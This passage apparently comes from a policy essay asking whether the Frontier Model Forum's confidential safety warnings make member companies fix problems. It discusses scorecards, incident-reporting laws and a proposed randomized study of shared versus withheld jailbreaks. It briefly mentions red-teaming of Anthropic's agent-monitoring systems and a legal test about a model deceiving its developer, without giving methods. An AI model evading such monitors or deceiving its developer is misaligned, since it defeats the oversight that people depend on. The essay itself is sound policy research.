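Grades differ more by Forum membership than by whether a company signed the code, but nine companies are too few to show that membership matters more, and the AI Act binds Meta whether or not it signs. The institute also observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. xAI is not a Forum member but revised its framework alongside four members, as one would expect if the law were the cause.

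Incident-reporting laws may also affect sharing. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act generally allows 72 hours. But a theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Most of the break-ins of summer 2026 would not count unless regulators decided that a model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

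Companies also respond to the same news and customers. Anthropic searched its records after reading OpenAI's public announcement, which it could have done without belonging to any forum. Large customers often expect security certificates, which *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists among the few kinds of outside assurance that developers obtain. The paper reports little evidence that outsiders check company-wide controls or whether a company follows its own safety framework.

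That gap limits every scorecard, because a company can publish a standard and neglect it, or protect its weights well and publish nothing about it. Publishing more may make the FMF's members look safer than they are, while fixes they make after a confidential warning may not appear in any public document. A scorecard could therefore show no change after March 2025 even if the agreement worked.

Testing a company's systems directly can reveal problems that no policy document would. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities, although Anthropic has the best grades in the index and the highest score from Stelling and colleagues, at 34 per cent. METR is not entirely independent of the companies it compares, since it has run pilot risk assessments with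 five FMF members and receives free use of their models. This is a smaller problem for its comparison of policies, which readers can check against the quoted texts.

### A study that could separate the causes

The best way to rule out the effect of differences between companies is to compare each company with itself. Suppose outside testers collect 40 jailbreaks that work on the model of one Frontier Model Forum member. The Forum picks 20 at random, sends them to the company right away and holds back the other 20 for a month. The testers then retry all 40. The company's size, culture, customers and legal duties are the same for both halves, so any difference in how many still work probably comes from the warnings.

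Suppose, as an invented example, that after a month 14 of the 20 shared jailbreaks (70 per cent) have stopped working, against 8 of the 20 that the FMF held back (40 per cent). The company would have fixed 40 per cent without help, so sharing would have added 30 percentage points. The margin of error would be about 29 points either way, so the result would barely rule out chance. With 100 jailbreaks in each half and the same percentages fixed, the margin would fall to about 13 points. Testers could also repeat the experiment with the other five members.

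The main objection is ethical, because delaying a warning leaves people exposed. The FMF could limit the experiment to jailbreaks with the lowest rating on its draft severity scale, but companies might respond differently to serious ones. Similarities between jailbreaks could also make sharing look less useful than it is, because a filter that stops one shared jailbreak may stop several related ones that were held back.

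Nobody could randomly withhold protection for model weights, so that part of the study would need auditors. They would check the same list of controls at each company, such as who can copy the weights and whether an alarm sounds when someone tries, and look for internal records that link a change to a particular warning. Gomez and colleagues describe ways to protect secrets during such work, including giving auditors different levels of access and letting them examine sensitive material only in a controlled room. The auditors could then publish combined results without describing any company's defences.

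New members would allow a comparison over time, and the FMF has said it wants to share with more developers. If several joined at different dates, auditors could check whether each company's controls improved after it joined, and whether those still waiting improved just as much. SB 53 and the press would affect both groups, so they would be less likely to explain a difference between them. Ideally a lottery would set the order, so that the most eager company did not always join first.

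Even then, the answer would be imprecise, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and the study would cover just three or four new members. Researchers would probably learn more from records of what each company changed, and why, than from the average. Auditors would also have to take their first measurements before any new member received its first warning, so the FMF would have to arrange the study before it expands.
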